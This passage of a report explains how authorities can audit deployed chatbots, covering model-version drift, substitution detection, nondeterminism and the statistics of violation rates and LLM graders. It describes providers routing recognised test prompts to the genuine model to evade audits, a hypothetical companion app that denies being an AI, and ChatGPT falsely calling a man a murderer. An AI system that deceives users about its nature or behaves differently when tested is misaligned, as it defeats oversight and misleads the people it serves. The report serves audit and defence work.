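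The companion app's company may not know which model it is using either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 widely used unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found cases of model substitution and false claims about which model was answering. A company that bought access from one of them could unknowingly hand over records that name the wrong model.

### Auditing the same name at different dates

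Researchers noticed early on that chatbots were changing without explanation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly different versions. The study therefore shows how much a product can change between versions, but not that a snapshot changed.

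The same can happen behind an alias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI could redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the tests.

Facchini looked at what happens to a snapshot over a year. Each model in the study read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and name, which suggested a gender and an origin. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls. Facchini ran this audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and again on 18 and 19 October 2026 with five additional pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls. The first round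 covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and Facchini added one from Anthropic in 2026.

By September 2026, Google and Mistral had shut down their models from the first round, and Together AI, the host Facchini had used for DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it. Only OpenAI's dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available the same way. Facchini sent it prompts that were byte-for-byte identical to those used a year before.

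For that snapshot, Facchini compared nine effects across the two years, including the premium for founders from elite universities and the differences between name groups. A joint test of all nine showed that the pattern had changed (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). The F value compares the size of the nine changes with what chance differences among the 36 founder names would produce. If nothing had changed, a value this large would occur in about one in 200 comparisons. The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. French names had carried a premium of 0.30 standard deviations over White American ones, and this disappeared. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, close to the September figure.

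The evidence for a change in any one effect is much weaker than the joint result. If each answer counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite premium remains significant after correcting for the nine effects tested (p = 0.029). But answers about the same founder name tend to be similar, so Facchini also ran a stricter analysis that treats the 36 names as the units. No single effect remained significant after correction in that analysis, and the p-value for the elite premium was 0.585. An authority could argue from these data that the snapshot's behavior had changed, but it would have only weak evidence that the elite premium in particular had fallen.

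OpenAI could raise other objections. Facchini formed the hypothesis after collecting both rounds. Facchini also ran each audit only once per date, so it is hard to know how much results normally vary between runs. Another of OpenAI's models, gpt-5.6-sol, seemed to shift considerably within a single run.

In 2025 Facchini's software did not store the field naming the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that gpt-4.1 produced the first set of answers is the code that requested that model. An authority missing the same records would have trouble proving the system element of a breach, even if it had thousands of outputs.

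These data don't show what caused the change. OpenAI may have altered the infrastructure, a filter or a setting around the same weights, or replaced the weights themselves. Facchini therefore claims only that the responses returned under the model's name had changed. That is enough reason for an authority not to treat a test from September 2025 as a description of the system in September 2026. Accusing OpenAI of secretly swapping the model would require evidence from inside the company.

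Which version answered matters for rules that rely on a periodic audit. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result can serve as evidence of compliance for up to a year. For much of that time, the employer may be using a different version from the one that was audited.

An authority can still use an old result to decide where to look. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 audits that used the original pitch, whichever company's model was judging, but the form of the advantage varied. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. Its successor gave them only about €9,400 more, but the gap in how often founders got any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. An investigator who again measured bias only by the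 amount given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

### How much warning providers give

In October 2026, Facchini also read the public documents of the five developers and Together AI to see how much notice they give before withdrawing a model. The table lists the notice periods for ordinary, generally available models.

| Company | Notice its documents state | Notice it gave for a model in the study |
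|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks (3 days for redirects) | Only a removal date |
| Google | None | About 3½ months |

Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the notice given in two cases, and in both the provider gave half of what its documents had led customers to expect. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason.

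None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the company will give notice of changes. The periods in the table come from documentation, which the companies can rewrite whenever they like, and they cover only the retirement or replacement of a model. Companies rarely publish the date of a change to how they serve a model that stays in use, so an authority usually has to detect those changes itself. Facchini was the only person who coded the documents, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms in private.

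### Comparing two sets of outputs

One way to detect a change is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether the same system could plausibly have produced two sets of outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a version for language models that needs only the text of the answers.

The investigator first collects answers from a reference and from the live service, using the same prompts and settings. If the developer has published the weights, the reference can be a copy of the model running on the investigator's computer. For a closed model, it can be answers the same service gave earlier. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

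Next comes a measure of distance. The investigator lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same fragment of text. Answers from a single system differ from one another too, so the method compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between them:

distance = (average within the reference) + (average within the live set) − 2 × (average between the two)

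Suppose two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two live answers, but a reference answer and a live one match at only 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If one system had produced both sets, the distance would be close to zero, though seldom exactly zero because the samples are small.

To test whether chance could explain a distance of 10, the investigator pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and computes the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand distances produced by chance alone. If only three of them are 10 or more, the p-value is about 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the original difference.

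Gao and colleagues tried the method on models that they had quantized or *watermarked* (altered so that the text carries a hidden statistical mark). With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected the alteration 77.4% of the time in the median case. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted two common levels of precision as legitimate and flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both levels. They flagged 11 services, some of which gave answers about as far from the reference as an entirely different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

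Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the test, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that none of the companies saw the results before publication. In a contested case, a rival that had failed would bring up Liang's role.

An authority could probably use the method on a chat website. At the pace Wang and colleagues kept to, an investigator could collect 250 answers in an afternoon. The investigator would have to compare them with an earlier set from the same site, and should therefore collect that set on the day the denial appears, before anyone knows whether it will matter. A difference between the two sets could still be a false lead. For example, the answers could differ only because the hidden instructions contain the day's date.

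### What a difference proves, and what no difference proves

A significant difference shows that something changed, but not that the change affected the behavior the case is about. For example, a new filter for medical questions might not affect the companion app's denials.

Finding no difference is also weak evidence that nothing changed, since the test may have been too insensitive. An authority that recorded a denial in October and wants to show that it tested the same system in December would do better to use an *equivalence test*, as Facchini's study does. This checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a stated size. For gpt-4.1, the data ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations in five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, but couldn't rule out a change of 0.1 in any of them.

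Tests that rely only on a model's text can often miss a substitution. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions, but the programs did no better than chance. When they tried Gao and colleagues' test on smaller models quantized to 8 bits, it detected the change less than 20% of the time. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, which dilutes the difference. It can also recognize the prompts that testers typically use and send those to the genuine model.

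Methods that use the probabilities behind an answer are more sensitive to changes in a model than methods that use only the text. Chauvin and colleagues compared their probability method with Gao and colleagues' text method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The probability method had an average AUROC of 0.915, against 0.67 for the text method. Chauvin and colleagues then ran their method every hour for more than four months on 189 model endpoints operated by ten companies.

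An hourly test that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time would raise a false alarm about every four days. Chauvin and colleagues therefore set a very high threshold, reporting a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. None was at OpenAI, but their data overlap with only the first few months of the year that Facchini studied, and their test could have missed a small change.

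When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model. A provider can also obstruct it. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 fragments of output from its GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter, which would make such monitoring more expensive.

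Two methods from October 2026 address providers that cheat selectively. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, services that pass a customer's requests to another company's model. A relay may recognize some test questions and use the promised model only for those. The method therefore tests each question separately, sorting the answers into categories and comparing how often each category occurs. It then combines the results so that a strong signal from a few questions isn't lost among the rest.

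*API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognize, and takes one answer to each. An investigator with a copy of the claimed model calculates how likely that model would be to write each answer, and counts the very improbable ones. The method adjusts for the temperature the service seems to be using, and raises an alarm only if the count is higher than legitimate differences in settings and software would explain. This makes it better suited to supporting an accusation of substitution than a test that reacts to any change.

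### Checking an output against known weights

All of these methods describe a service in general. An authority that has a recorded denial may want to know whether a particular set of weights produced that text. Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to check this.

The most common kind of serving software chooses each fragment at random by adding noise to the model's scores for the possible fragments and picking the one with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, and anyone who knows the generator's starting number, the *seed*, can reproduce the noise. An investigator who has the weights, the full prompt, the settings and the seed can work out which fragment the software should have picked at each point and compare it with the recorded text.

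In the experiments, more than 98% of the fragments matched exactly. The rest differed because computers round their calculations slightly differently. The method allows for this by measuring how far the recorded fragment fell short of the expected one. A small gap is probably harmless rounding, but a series of large gaps suggests a different model or setting. With 300 fragments of text (a few paragraphs), the method could distinguish a full-precision model from a 4-bit version almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. It was less reliable at detecting small changes in temperature when the investigator and the provider used different types of chip.

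This method is useful to an authority because it would make it hard for a provider to substitute different weights. If the provider handed over a better-behaved model than the one the public used, that model's output wouldn't match the recorded denial. But a mismatch wouldn't prove deception, because a missing line in the hidden instructions could also cause one.

The difficulty is getting everything the check requires. Investigators can already run it on models whose weights are public, using their own queries with randomness turned off so that they don't need a seed. For a closed model, they would need the provider's weights and hidden instructions, which the Commission can demand from providers of general-purpose models. For a past conversation, they would also need the seed, which the provider may not have recorded.

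In other approaches, the provider supplies proof with each answer. It can send a compact summary of the model's internal activity, which an investigator with the weights can verify. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model afterwards and send the matching summary. Cryptographic proofs would be much stronger, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a fairly small model would take at least 18 days. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which program is running, though this too works only if providers adopt it.

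### An output that disappeared after an update

In a Norwegian case, OpenAI updated ChatGPT before any authority got involved. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb argued that OpenAI had breached Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate.

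By then OpenAI had released a new model that could search the web. The complaint says this might make ChatGPT "less likely" to repeat the story, but noyb's press release of the same day, *AI hallucinations* (2025), says that ChatGPT had stopped repeating it. An official who typed in Holmen's question that week would probably have seen nothing wrong. The evidence of the false answer was the original conversation, which still existed. The complaint quotes it and identifies it by a permanent link.

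The update doesn't undo an earlier breach, but it makes the remedy harder to decide. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and train the model further so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It argues that the false information may still be in the model, even if the web search keeps it out of the answers. Tests on the website can't settle this, because a correct answer could come from the search or from changed weights. An authority would have to run the model with the search switched off. To examine the model that made the original statement, it would first have to identify the version, which the complaint doesn't name.

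The case was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb's page on it, where the last entry is a June 2025 update from the Irish Data Protection Commission. The Commission has become the lead authority, although noyb had argued in the complaint that OpenAI's Irish office had no substantial say over ChatGPT and that the Norwegian authority should decide.

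## Why answers vary, and how to count violations

Even after an authority has identified the version, it may get different answers to the same question. The companion app may tell one user that it is an AI and, a second later, tell another user who typed the same words that it is a person. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how servers do arithmetic. An authority therefore can't check a recorded denial just by asking again, and it needs statistics to estimate how often the app breaks the rule.

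### Deliberate randomness

The temperature setting controls how much chance matters when the software picks each fragment of text. The model gives every possible fragment a score. The software divides each score by the temperature and then turns the results into probabilities:

probability of a fragment = e^(score ÷ temperature) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all fragments)

Suppose a model can begin its answer to "Are you an AI?" only with "Yes" or "No", and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 97% and 3%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "No" is about 0.1%, and at 2, it is 15%. At zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, so it never picks "No".

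An authority that changes the temperature is therefore testing a system that the public doesn't use. In this example, a test at temperature zero would hide every denial. For another question, it could exaggerate the problem, because if "No" had a 51% probability, the model would give a denial every time.

Investigators often can't change the temperature anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets a temperature other than the default. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same restriction for that model. A developer quotes a similar error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. The restriction matters little for an audit of a consumer product, because the audit should use the product's own settings.

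Small random differences can have large effects in AI systems that take actions as well as generate text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human. Each of those steps changes what the agent reads next, so the runs become more different as they continue.

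Hydari and Iqbal point out that reusing the seed of the random-number generator gives the same choices only if the model, its full input, the settings and the numerical details of the computation are also the same. Reusing the seed doesn't prevent a web page or a database entry from changing. If the companion app uses earlier chats, two users who type the same question give the model different inputs.

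### Rounding and server load

Because of rounding, a model's answers often differ even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

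A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every fragment. The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, when two fragments have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first, and everything after that point may be different.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the changing order when a model produces text to the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together for efficiency. The chip splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers used to explain the changing order mainly by the many processors on a chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable sequence.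 The paper rejects that explanation for text generation because the same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 fragments of text (tokens), which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

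Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of the serving software SGLang have since cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different method, in which the server produces text the fast way, checks it, and redoes the parts that fail the check. The server can limit this process to the requests that need it, so a provider could in principle switch it on for an inspection without slowing down the whole service.

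Karvonen and colleagues note that the fix guarantees identical results only when the hardware and serving software stay the same, while real services often mix several kinds of both. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type and number of chips, and the precision of the arithmetic, changed a model's answers and accuracy even with random sampling turned off. Providers also don't necessarily use the fix. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compared thousands of answers from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds and found sparse differences.

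### What a failed repeat proves

Suppose the companion app's engineers type in the investigator's question 50 times, and the app correctly says it is an AI every time. If the app denies being an AI in 2% of such conversations, there was a 36% chance of that result (0.98⁵⁰). Their test is very weak evidence that the recorded denial never happened. It is even weaker if the engineers started a fresh conversation and the recorded denial came at the end of a long one.

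A very large number of failed repeats would be a bigger problem for the authority. If the company reran the whole conversation 10,000 times on the same version without getting a denial, the original denial would have to be a rare event, and a court might reasonably ask whether the transcript is complete or genuine. The authority would then need good evidence of how its staff made the record.

It is more useful to check whether the same kind of breach recurs than whether the same words do, because the exact words of a long answer may never recur, as the Feynman experiment shows. This could matter under the EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which in some cases requires the result to be "reproducible". An authority could argue that a result is reproducible if it appears in a stable share of attempts, say five in a hundred, even though no single attempt is certain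 to produce it.

A single screenshot of an app denying that it is an AI doesn't show how often the app does so. It might happen in most conversations or in one in a million. If a user posted the screenshot because it was surprising, it doesn't show what happened in the conversations that nobody posted.

### Deciding what to count

Before calculating a violation rate, the authority has to decide what to count, such as replies or conversations. If the app denies being an AI in 1.2% of replies to the question, a user who asks five times in one conversation has almost a 6% chance of at least one denial, assuming the replies are independent. The provider will prefer the lower rate per reply, and the authority the higher rate per conversation. The legal rule should determine which rate to use, and the investigators should write down their choice before they see any results.

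They also need a rule for answers that are hard to classify. The companion app might reply "What makes you ask?", which isn't a denial but doesn't disclose anything. Leaving such answers out can distort the result. In Facchini's year-long audit of investment decisions, 251 of the 248,400 responses didn't follow the requested format. In one model's run, these responses were concentrated in certain hours and among certain kinds of founder, and dropping them would have made that model look more biased than it was. Facchini recovered all 251 with a fixed rule. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, also calculates each score as if the tool had flagged every undecided case. An authority could calculate its rate twice, once with the evasive answers as breaches and once without, and see whether the case depends on how it counts them.

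Raw totals can also mislead. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), language models posed as customers of a simulated flight-booking assistant and looked for breaches of 20 rules. One model with no special training recorded 620 breaches per 100 conversations, but 88% of them concerned just three rules. The researchers therefore preferred to count how many different rules the assistant broke at least once.

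### From a count to a rate

Suppose investigators hold 1,000 separate conversations with the companion app, each with a different natural wording of the question, and record 12 denials, an observed rate of 1.2%. Another 1,000 conversations might easily have given 8 denials or 17, so the authority needs a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates that fit the observation.

The simplest textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.5% to 1.9%. It works badly for rare events. With no denials, it would run from 0% to 0%, as if the authority had proved that the app never fails. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every possible true rate under which the observed result wouldn't be surprising.

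If the true rate is p, the share of denials in samples of n conversations varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The method keeps p if the observed share, written p̂, is within that distance. The limits of the interval are the two rates at which it is exactly that far away, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

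This is a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are:

p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.012 and n = 1,000, this becomes (0.01392 ± 0.00702) ÷ 1.00384. The interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%.

Under a rule that allows denials in up to 1% of conversations, this isn't enough to prove a violation, even though the observed rate is above the limit, because an app with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce 12 or more denials in about 30% of such tests. If the limit were 0.5%, the whole interval would lie above it and the authority would have a strong case. The hypothetical investigator's September result of 30 denials in 1,000 conversations gives an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, which is entirely above both limits.

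More conversations would narrow the interval. If the observed rate stayed at 1.2%, the authority would need about 9,500 conversations to bring the lower end above 1%. Proving a small breach of a numerical limit takes many more conversations than proving a large one.

The 95% describes the method, which captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. It is not a standard of proof. A court that applies the balance of probabilities needs to know how likely it is that the true rate is above 1%, and the answer depends on what the court assumes about the rate before seeing the data. If the court starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the 12 denials make it about 79% likely that the true rate is above 1%. That might satisfy a civil court but not a criminal one. The company could fairly object that the starting assumption makes a chatbot that always lies just as plausible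 as one that hardly ever does.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose the investigators hold 300 conversations and get no denials. If the true denial rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the test can only just rule out a 1% rate at the 95% confidence level. The app may still be failing almost one user in a hundred. In general, after n conversations without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

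Providers will often cite clean test results in their defence. If a company reports 300 tests without a failure, its app probably fails less than 1% of the time. That is useful under a rule with a 1% limit, but almost irrelevant under a rule that forbids any denial.

Rare violations are hard to find from outside. If the app denies being an AI once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one denial in n conversations is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 30,000. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions in three hours on chat websites. At that pace, one account would need 25 days without a break, and an authority that tested for only three days would probably miss the failure. If users asked the app whether it is an AI a million times a day, they would get about 100 false answers a day, or 300 during the three-day test.

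### Calls that share a prompt

All these calculations assume that each conversation is independent evidence about the app. That is often untrue, because investigators tend to write a few dozen prompts and send each one many times.

Suppose the investigators had instead sent each of 40 prompts 25 times, also for a total of 1,000 calls, and all 12 denials had come from one prompt. They would know that this prompt gets a denial about half the time, but they would know much less about the app in general. If one in 40 user questions has this effect, a new set of 40 prompts would contain no such questions about 36% of the time, and the test would find no denials. Another set might contain two or three.

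Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of calls per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers to the same prompt are, from 0 if the prompt makes no difference to 1 if it determines the answer completely. In this example m is 25 and ρ is about 0.46, so the design effect is about 12, and the 1,000 calls carry roughly as much information about the app's overall rate as 83 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 83 calls runs from about 0.2% to 6.5%, compared with 0.7% to 2.1% if all 1,000 calls are treated as independent. Even the wider interval is approximate, because all the denials came from one prompt. An authority would do better to find more prompts than to refine the formula, since sending 1,000 prompts once each gives much more information about the overall rate than sending 40 prompts 25 times,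 for the same money.

Answers to calls made at about the same time can also resemble each other. In one of Facchini's runs with gpt-5.6-sol, the premium for founders from elite universities was 0.27 standard deviations in the first half and 0.42 in the second. In a run with a Claude model, the service answered the first fifth of the calls much more slowly than the rest, which suggests that server conditions changed partway through. Facchini had sent the calls in blocks. An authority can reduce the problem by randomizing the order of its prompts and spreading the test over several days, provided the model version doesn't change in the meantime.

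### Repeated looks and many comparisons

If a model's true violation rate is exactly at the legal limit, a test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20, but only if the investigators run it once. If they check after every 1,000 conversations and stop as soon as the result differs significantly from the limit, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14% with up to five checks and about 19% with up to ten. If they kept checking forever, they would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

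The simplest remedy is to fix the number of conversations in advance. If the authority wants to be able to stop early, it can require stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Either way, the authority should record its plan before it starts, because the finished data don't show how many times the investigators checked the results.

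Testing many things at once has a similar effect. If an authority tests 20 companion apps whose true rates are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one fails a 5% test is 64%. The same goes for a single app tested in 20 languages. One remedy is the *Holm correction*, which sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on.

In Facchini's results, founders with French names lost their advantage within a year, but the statistical significance of this change depends on how the analysis handles dependence between answers and multiple comparisons. If every answer counts as independent, the p-value is below 0.001 even after a Holm correction for nine effects. In the stricter analysis by founder name, it is 0.015 before the correction and 0.131 after it. A company's expert would present the 0.131 figure, which is probably the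 right one to use.

These warnings apply to claims about rates and differences. Under a rule that forbids any denial, investigators may keep asking until they get one, but they should disclose how many times they asked. A court may feel misled if it later learns that the denial came on the 8,000th attempt, and the number of attempts will probably affect the remedy.

### When the grader is wrong

A person or a language model has to decide whether each answer is a denial. Reading thousands of transcripts is slow for people, so researchers and companies increasingly use a language model as the grader. Pinterest does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a language model made the labelling about 15 times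 faster and cut its cost by more than 90%.

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it doesn't flag. Suppose the companion app has a true denial rate of 1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader would produce the following result on average.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
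|---|---|---|---|
| Real denials | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The grader flags about 1.9% of the answers, nearly twice the true rate, and 99 of the 189 flags (52%) are wrong. Even a good grader that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable answers produces more false flags than correct ones here, because acceptable answers far outnumber denials. An authority that relied on the raw figure would accuse a company of exceeding the legal limit by 90% when it was exactly at the limit.

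When violations are rarer, a larger share of a grader's flags are wrong. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will be wrong in about half its flags. In *HALLMARK*, a tool that rarely flagged genuine citations was still wrong in three of its four flags.

### Correcting the rate

If the authority knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the share of flagged answers to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

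true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 1%, the correct rate.

Small errors in the specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the authority took the specificity to be 98.5%, it would calculate a rate of 0.4% instead of 1%. At 98%, the result would be negative, which is impossible. People have to measure the grader's error rates by labelling a set of answers by hand and comparing their labels with the grader's. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Suppose the staff label 200 denials and 200 acceptable answers, and the grader gets 180 and 198 of them right. The corrected rate is still 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 2.3%, even with 10,000 graded answers. Grading more answers by machine would barely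 narrow it. Labelling 5,000 acceptable answers instead of 200, with the same specificity, would narrow it to about 0.6% to 1.4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction fails. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The closer this quantity is to 0, the more the formula magnifies any mistake. The correction can also fail if the grader's accuracy is measured on one model's answers and the figures are used for another's. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, the quantity was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In one such comparison, the corrected figures ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. An authority should therefore measure its grader's accuracy on the companion app's own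 answers, and measure it again before comparing the app with a competitor or a later version of itself.

### How good the graders are

Recent studies report very different accuracy for language models as graders, mostly because the grading tasks differ. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model judged whether answers gave useful help with harmful requests, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with a *kappa* of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But unsafe answers were deliberately over-represented in the sample, so the result is weak evidence of how many false flags the grader would raise where violations are rare.

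Mishra and colleagues got a much worse result. Programs with fixed criteria could check 16 of their 20 rules, such as a requirement to quote prices in US dollars. The other four required interpreting meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking, and the researchers used a language model to check these. On 207 cases, the model flagged 77% and human readers flagged only 20%. The model found 90% of the violations that the humans found, but only 24% of its flags were right. Three of the four rules that the model checked accounted for most of the 620 breaches per 100 conversations, so that total was probably far too high. The researchers then rescored all their results with fixed criteria.

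A grader can also be reliable on one kind of material and poor on another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a grader seldom missed a real violation, but between 29% and 100% of its flags were right, depending on the dataset and the question. It did especially badly on confidentiality, where it tended to treat ordinary professional work as a leak. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, the kind of advice many authorities would be testing. It also found that different graders often reached different verdicts on the same text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with 6,442 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

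Judging whether a chatbot denied being an AI is easier than judging financial advice, and a good grader might well reach the 99% specificity in the example. Some answers would still be hard to grade. "I'm only human, I make mistakes!" could be a denial or a figure of speech, and a denial inside a role-play that the user set up wouldn't break the rule. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts review wrongly flagged content at Pinterest, most of it turns out to be borderline rather than harmless. In a legal case, a lawyer or a judge, rather than the grader, has to decide whether a borderline answer breaks the rule.

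### Having people confirm the flags

An authority can best use an automated grader to find the answers that people should read. In the example, reading all 189 flagged answers would take a few hours and confirm 90 denials. The authority could show a court each of these specific violations, which it couldn't do with only a corrected percentage.

The 90 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the grader missed ten. To estimate how many it missed, people can also read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag. The sample has to be large, because with only ten denials among 9,811 unflagged answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one. A better approach is to tune the grader to flag too much, so that it misses very little, and have people discard the false alarms.

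Human readers make mistakes too, and an official who has spent weeks on an investigation may see denials that aren't there. Before Pinterest relies on a new measurement, it compares the grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people. An authority could do the same, with written criteria and readers who don't know how the grader classified each answer. It could mix unflagged answers in with the flagged ones so that the readers can't assume every case is a violation. When the three readers disagree about an answer, the authority can leave it out of the count and still have a case if enough clear denials remain.

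## Which prompts count as fair evidence

Whoever writes the questions can influence a test's result as much as whoever grades the answers. The companion app may look honest if investigators only open with a plain "Are you an AI?", but much worse if they always ask at the end of an hour of flirtation. The company will say, sometimes correctly, that the investigators chose their questions to get the answers they wanted.

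### How much the wording matters

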